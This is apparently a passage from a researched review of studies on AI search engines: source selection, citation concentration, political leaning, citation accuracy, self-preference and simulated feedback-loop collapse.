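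The effects are strongest in combination. One test used a query about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A short passage that repeated the game's name three times and said only that reviews were mixed scored higher than a longer one that named the publisher, Ubisoft, among sentences about a Nigerian town. On pairs like this, even the best retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these passages to mislead, so the failure rate in ordinary searches should be much lower. But a website owner could use the same tricks, and the errors can carry over into a chatbot's answers. A language model given the passages that the retrievers ranked higher performed 34% worse than it did with no documents.

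## How AI search engines choose and use their sources

An ordinary search engine gives the user a ranked list of results to choose from. An AI search engine chooses which results to use, writes a single answer and cites some of its sources. Each step can leave something out, and few users check. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits, according to *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

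Google users get AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, without asking for them. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented ordinary use. AI Overviews are less common for topics in the news. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026.

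### From the list to the answer

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries in July and August 2025. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3. Grok cited no pages in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

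Some later audits found longer lists of sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines and found that ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources per answer. But users may not see the whole list at first. AI Overviews, for example, show three sources until the user clicks for more.

Citations are also an incomplete record of what the model read. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a study of about 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages models seemed to visit and the pages they cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced individual claims and found that some rested on search results the answer never cited. Other claims, which were less factual than the rest, matched no retrieved page and probably came from the model's training.

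An answer can also cite a page but use little of it. Huang, Goyal and colleagues split answers into individual facts and checked which cited pages supported each one. In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media supported 22 percentage points less of the answer than the average cited page did. Someone who sees Reddit among the sources may therefore overestimate how much forum users contributed to the answer.

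### Are the citations concentrated on a few sites?

Auditors usually measure concentration with the Gini index. It is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single site receives nearly all of them. If four sites receive 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations, the index is 0.45.

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, every AI engine had a lower index than Google and Bing, so its citations were spread more evenly. This was partly because some engines gave so few citations that most sites appeared only once and none could dominate. Allaham and Diakopoulos found an index of 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. Across the four engines, 25 sites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59% of sites were cited only once.

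An engine can therefore draw on thousands of sites overall, but a user who asks one question sees only the few sources in that answer.

Studies disagree about whether AI search favours popular sites. Grossman and colleagues found that the first source was one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Aral and colleagues, who ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary search did, and to obscure sites less often. The two studies used different queries and places. When Grossman and colleagues counted all sources instead of only the first, the share from the top 1,000 sites was 1.3 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary search, a gap small enough that different queries could reverse it.

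### How different are the sources from ordinary search results?

Grossman and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of pages two lists share by the total number of distinct pages in the two lists. Two lists of ten pages with three in common have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. The last three rows of the table come from a smaller test, in which the researchers ran each of 100 queries twice.

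| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overview and ordinary Google results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary Google results | 0.16 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary Google results, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overview, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

The three Google products choose different pages, but conventional search engines also overlap little with each other. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google and Bing overlapped by only 0.14, less than Google did with either of its AI products (0.23 and 0.21). But the AI products were less stable. Two runs of the same query in AI Overviews scored 0.69 on this measure, and the score fell to 0.49 when the researchers made trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's".

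The systems also cite different kinds of sites. Huang, Goyal and colleagues sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems. GPT-4o mini with web search took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference sites and 0.1% from social media. For AI Overviews, the figures were about 10% and 8.5%.

Site owners also influence which sources AI search engines use. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them tell Google in their robots.txt files not to use their pages for Gemini. This instruction doesn't apply to AI Overviews, yet AI Overviews also cited such sites less often than ordinary search did, and the researchers could not explain why. Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones do, so blocking can create selection bias in live answers as well as in training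 data.

### Languages and owners

For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Li, Guan and colleagues sent 500 English queries and their Chinese translations to both engines in June and July 2026. Baidu, China's largest search engine, generated an AI overview for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones. Google generated one for about 97% of the queries in each language.

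Citations in Baidu's Chinese overviews were far more concentrated than in Google's, with a Gini index of 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google in Chinese and 0.462 in English. Baidu's most-cited sites included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service, and a single site received 27.1% of all Baidu's citations. Google's Chinese and English overviews shared only 179 of 5,341 sites, so the language of the question largely determines whose pages a user sees, even within one company.

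The answers themselves were fairly similar, with typical scores of 0.70 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. A high score mostly shows that two texts discuss the same thing, so they could still disagree on a fact. The questions came from English-speaking Bing users, so the audit probably missed subjects on which Chinese and English sources differ most.

Google's AI products also favour Google's own sites. Both AI Overviews and Gemini cited YouTube more often than ordinary Google search did. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which covers 17,211 citations, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most often (3.2%), while the Chinese model DeepSeek most often cited the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall (3.1%).

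### Political leaning

Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Zhang and colleagues found that the sources leaned left on average in all eight engines, including Google and Bing. Gemini took 6.4% of its rated citations from far-left sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than ordinary Google search.

These results are compatible, because AI Overviews could lean left by an absolute standard and still be less left-leaning than the search results below them. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), earlier research found that ordinary Google results tend to favour left-leaning outlets. An audit that tests only AI engines could blame the language model for a leaning that comes from the search engine.

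Aral and colleagues also found more low-credibility sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found a small difference for questions about American politicians. Among rated sources, 10.6% had questionable credibility in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

An AI search engine's answer can favor one side even when its sources are balanced. On 1,000 debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

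### Do the cited pages support the claims?

An answer can fail this test because a cited page doesn't support the claim beside it, or because a claim has no citation. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, six of them have citations, and five of those citations support their claims. Citation accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, but only half of the claims are supported. Published rates differ partly because researchers count different things.

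In a 2023 audit of four engines, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40 to 68% for three answer engines. It also covers "deep research" agents, which search for longer and write reports. For the best of these, based on GPT-5, 12.5% of statements were unsupported.

Other tests of such agents give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. In a second test, based on tasks from Perplexity users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

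*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the specific claim. When models searched more, factual support got worse, while the links were as likely as before to work and be relevant. A reader who only checks that a source exists and is on the right subject would miss most of these errors.

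### What makes a model use one document more than another

Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested several traits of cited pages and found that Wikipedia pages supported 2.6 percentage points more of the answer than average in GPT-4o mini and 5.4 points more in AI Overviews. The first source cited also had a small advantage. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone had a 13.8-point disadvantage.

The researchers found that page length had the largest effect in both systems, but much of this effect comes from their method. Pages under 200 words supported 13 to 18 points less of the answer than average. The researchers split each page into blocks and counted only the block that best matched each fact, which gives a long page more chances to match. When they averaged the blocks instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Forum posts are often short, so the method may also explain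 part of their low score.

Search also made GPT-4o mini's language more confident. Tentative words such as "perhaps" fell from 2.5% to 1.5% of its text when it could search, a drop of 40%. Words of certainty fell by only 30%, from 1.0% to 0.7%. This comparison is between answers written with and without search, so it doesn't show that the summaries were more confident than the pages they cited.

### Human labels and machine-written text

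Retrievers trained on relevance labels tend to rank machine-written passages slightly higher than human-written ones. The model that writes the answer may also favor some documents over others, and this seems to depend on how it identifies who wrote them.

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, used 1,000 questions, each with one relevant document among the search results. They had Llama 3 rewrite documents to create machine-written versions, then told models whether a human or a machine had written each document, sometimes falsely.

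All three models the researchers tested cited the relevant document more reliably when it was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written. In one test with Llama 3, 59.9% of citations went to the relevant document with these labels, and 44.8% when the researchers swapped them. For GPT-4, the figures were 66.1% and 60.3%. Across all the tests, swapping the labels changed attribution quality by 3 to 18 percentage points.

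The effect remained when humans had written every document and only the labels differed, so the labels caused it, not the writing. The labels had much less influence on whether the answer was correct. The models are now old, and web pages rarely carry such labels, but Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that a site owner could exploit the preference by adding a human author's name.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, gave GPT-5.2 unlabelled text from the pages that ChatGPT had cited for a question, after replacing one page with an article that GPT-5.2 had written from its own earlier answer. GPT-5.2 cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other pages that seemed to be machine-written 9.4% of the time, and human-written pages 7.4% of the time.

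So GPT-5.2 had little or no preference for machine-written text in general, but a strong one for articles based on its own answers. Quality explains only part of this. Even among pages that scored full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, it cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. It may also have favoured its own articles because each summarised an answer drawn from all the original pages, and so probably contained more of the useful facts than any one of them. Druck and Smith suggest testing whether a model also favours articles by a different model, which would help to separate these explanations.

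The two experiments are compatible because a model can favour both documents labelled as human-written and unlabelled text that agrees with what it would have generated.

### Does retrieval reduce group bias?

Search can give a model facts that counter a stereotype or documents that repeat it. The clearest tests compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without documents, and their results conflict.

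*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotyped answers. Gender bias in English rose with all three retrievers tested, including one that only counted words shared by the question and the document. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, bias rose sharply with just three documents, then levelled off or fell with more than five. The share of stereotyped documents alone did not predict how biased the answers were.

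In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found that, across more than 13 types of bias, models gave fewer stereotyped answers with retrieved documents than without them, although step-by-step reasoning increased bias. Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied documents give a model something other than the stereotype to base its answer on.

The difference may come from the documents, since the two studies used different collections, though their models and tests also differed. *No Free Lunch* (2024) concludes that retrieval can make a model less fair even when users are careful about their sources. In an extreme case where all the data was unfair, reordering the documents barely helped, while summarising them before the model read them reduced the harm most. All three studies used fixed collections, so they don't show whether a chatbot becomes more or less prejudiced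 when it searches the live web.

### Simulations of the feedback loop

AI search can also influence its own future sources. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the best running shoes and publish an article based on the answer. Once a search engine indexes the article, the chatbot can retrieve it to answer the next person, who might publish another article. Unlike model collapse, this loop doesn't require training a new model.

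*Spiral of Silence*, a 2024 simulation study, examined such a loop in question answering. Abolghasemi and colleagues cite it among the evidence that machine-written text may consistently outrank human writing, making human writing less visible.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how search rankings change as machine-written text accumulates. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added 20 machine-written articles per question, one at a time. When the machine-written articles made up half of the pages, they filled 68% of the top ten places under the keyword formula BM25 and 76% with a language model as the ranker. At two-thirds of the pages, they filled about 80% with either method.

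Accuracy stayed at about 68% with BM25 and rose slightly to 70% with the language model. A company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of the human-written sources had disappeared.

The simulation gave the machine-written articles some advantages. The model that wrote them was instructed to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, which probably explains why BM25 favoured them here, although it often favours human text. They also contained the right answer more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%), so they deserved some of their success.

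In a second test, Yu and colleagues added articles with deliberate errors. Once these articles made up at least half of the pages, they filled 19 to 24% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings, while the language model excluded almost all of them. Even with BM25, the model that wrote the answers cited them at most 0.5% of the time.

Druck and Smith simulated the whole loop, including the articles written from earlier answers. They asked questions such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, repeating each one ten times per round. At first the ten answers named different people. In each round, an article by GPT-5.2 replaced one of the original pages. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Many of the first answers had named Ninja, but none of the final ones did.

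A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, where there was no list to compare, said essentially the same thing. This happened in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the most realistic version, the model's articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. Of 742 questions that asked for comparisons, 7% had collapsed at the start and 74% at the end. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no articles.

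The citation rates help explain the speed. If a model cites its own article 38.9% of the time and each of nine other pages about 8% of the time, its article receives 38.9/(38.9 + 72), or about 35%, of the citations. The model's next answer, and any article based on that answer, will depend heavily on a single page.

Chance partly determines which answers survive. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time. Low variety is appropriate when a question has only one right answer. The simulation left out new human writing, which could slow or prevent the collapse on the real web.

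### Measurements of the live web

Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI detector on 19,154 pages from the live web that four AI search engines had cited, and it flagged about 16% as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Nearly all the flagged pages were from sites outside the 25 most cited. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written but flagged none of the 200 human-written texts it was tested on.

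Druck and Smith got much higher figures for ChatGPT, with 38.9% of cited pages flagged in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and machine writing. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or people, which attract a lot of marketing. On their more general questions, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June.

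These figures don't show that AI search engines prefer machine-written pages, because an engine that ignored authorship would also cite many of them. By one estimate, AI had written or edited text on about a third of the English-only pages in a 2026 web crawl. The figures also don't show that the loop has begun. To show that, researchers would need to know which pages came from an engine's own answers, and they can't learn this from a detector.

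The same problem limits the remedies. A search engine could filter out machine-written pages, but detectors make mistakes, and in the simulations one missed article was sometimes enough to start a collapse. It could instead remove near-duplicates so that the model draws on a wider range of pages, but this works only if different views exist online. Neither method would detect ChatGPT's influence on an article if a journalist asked it for the best films of all time and then wrote about its choices unaided.
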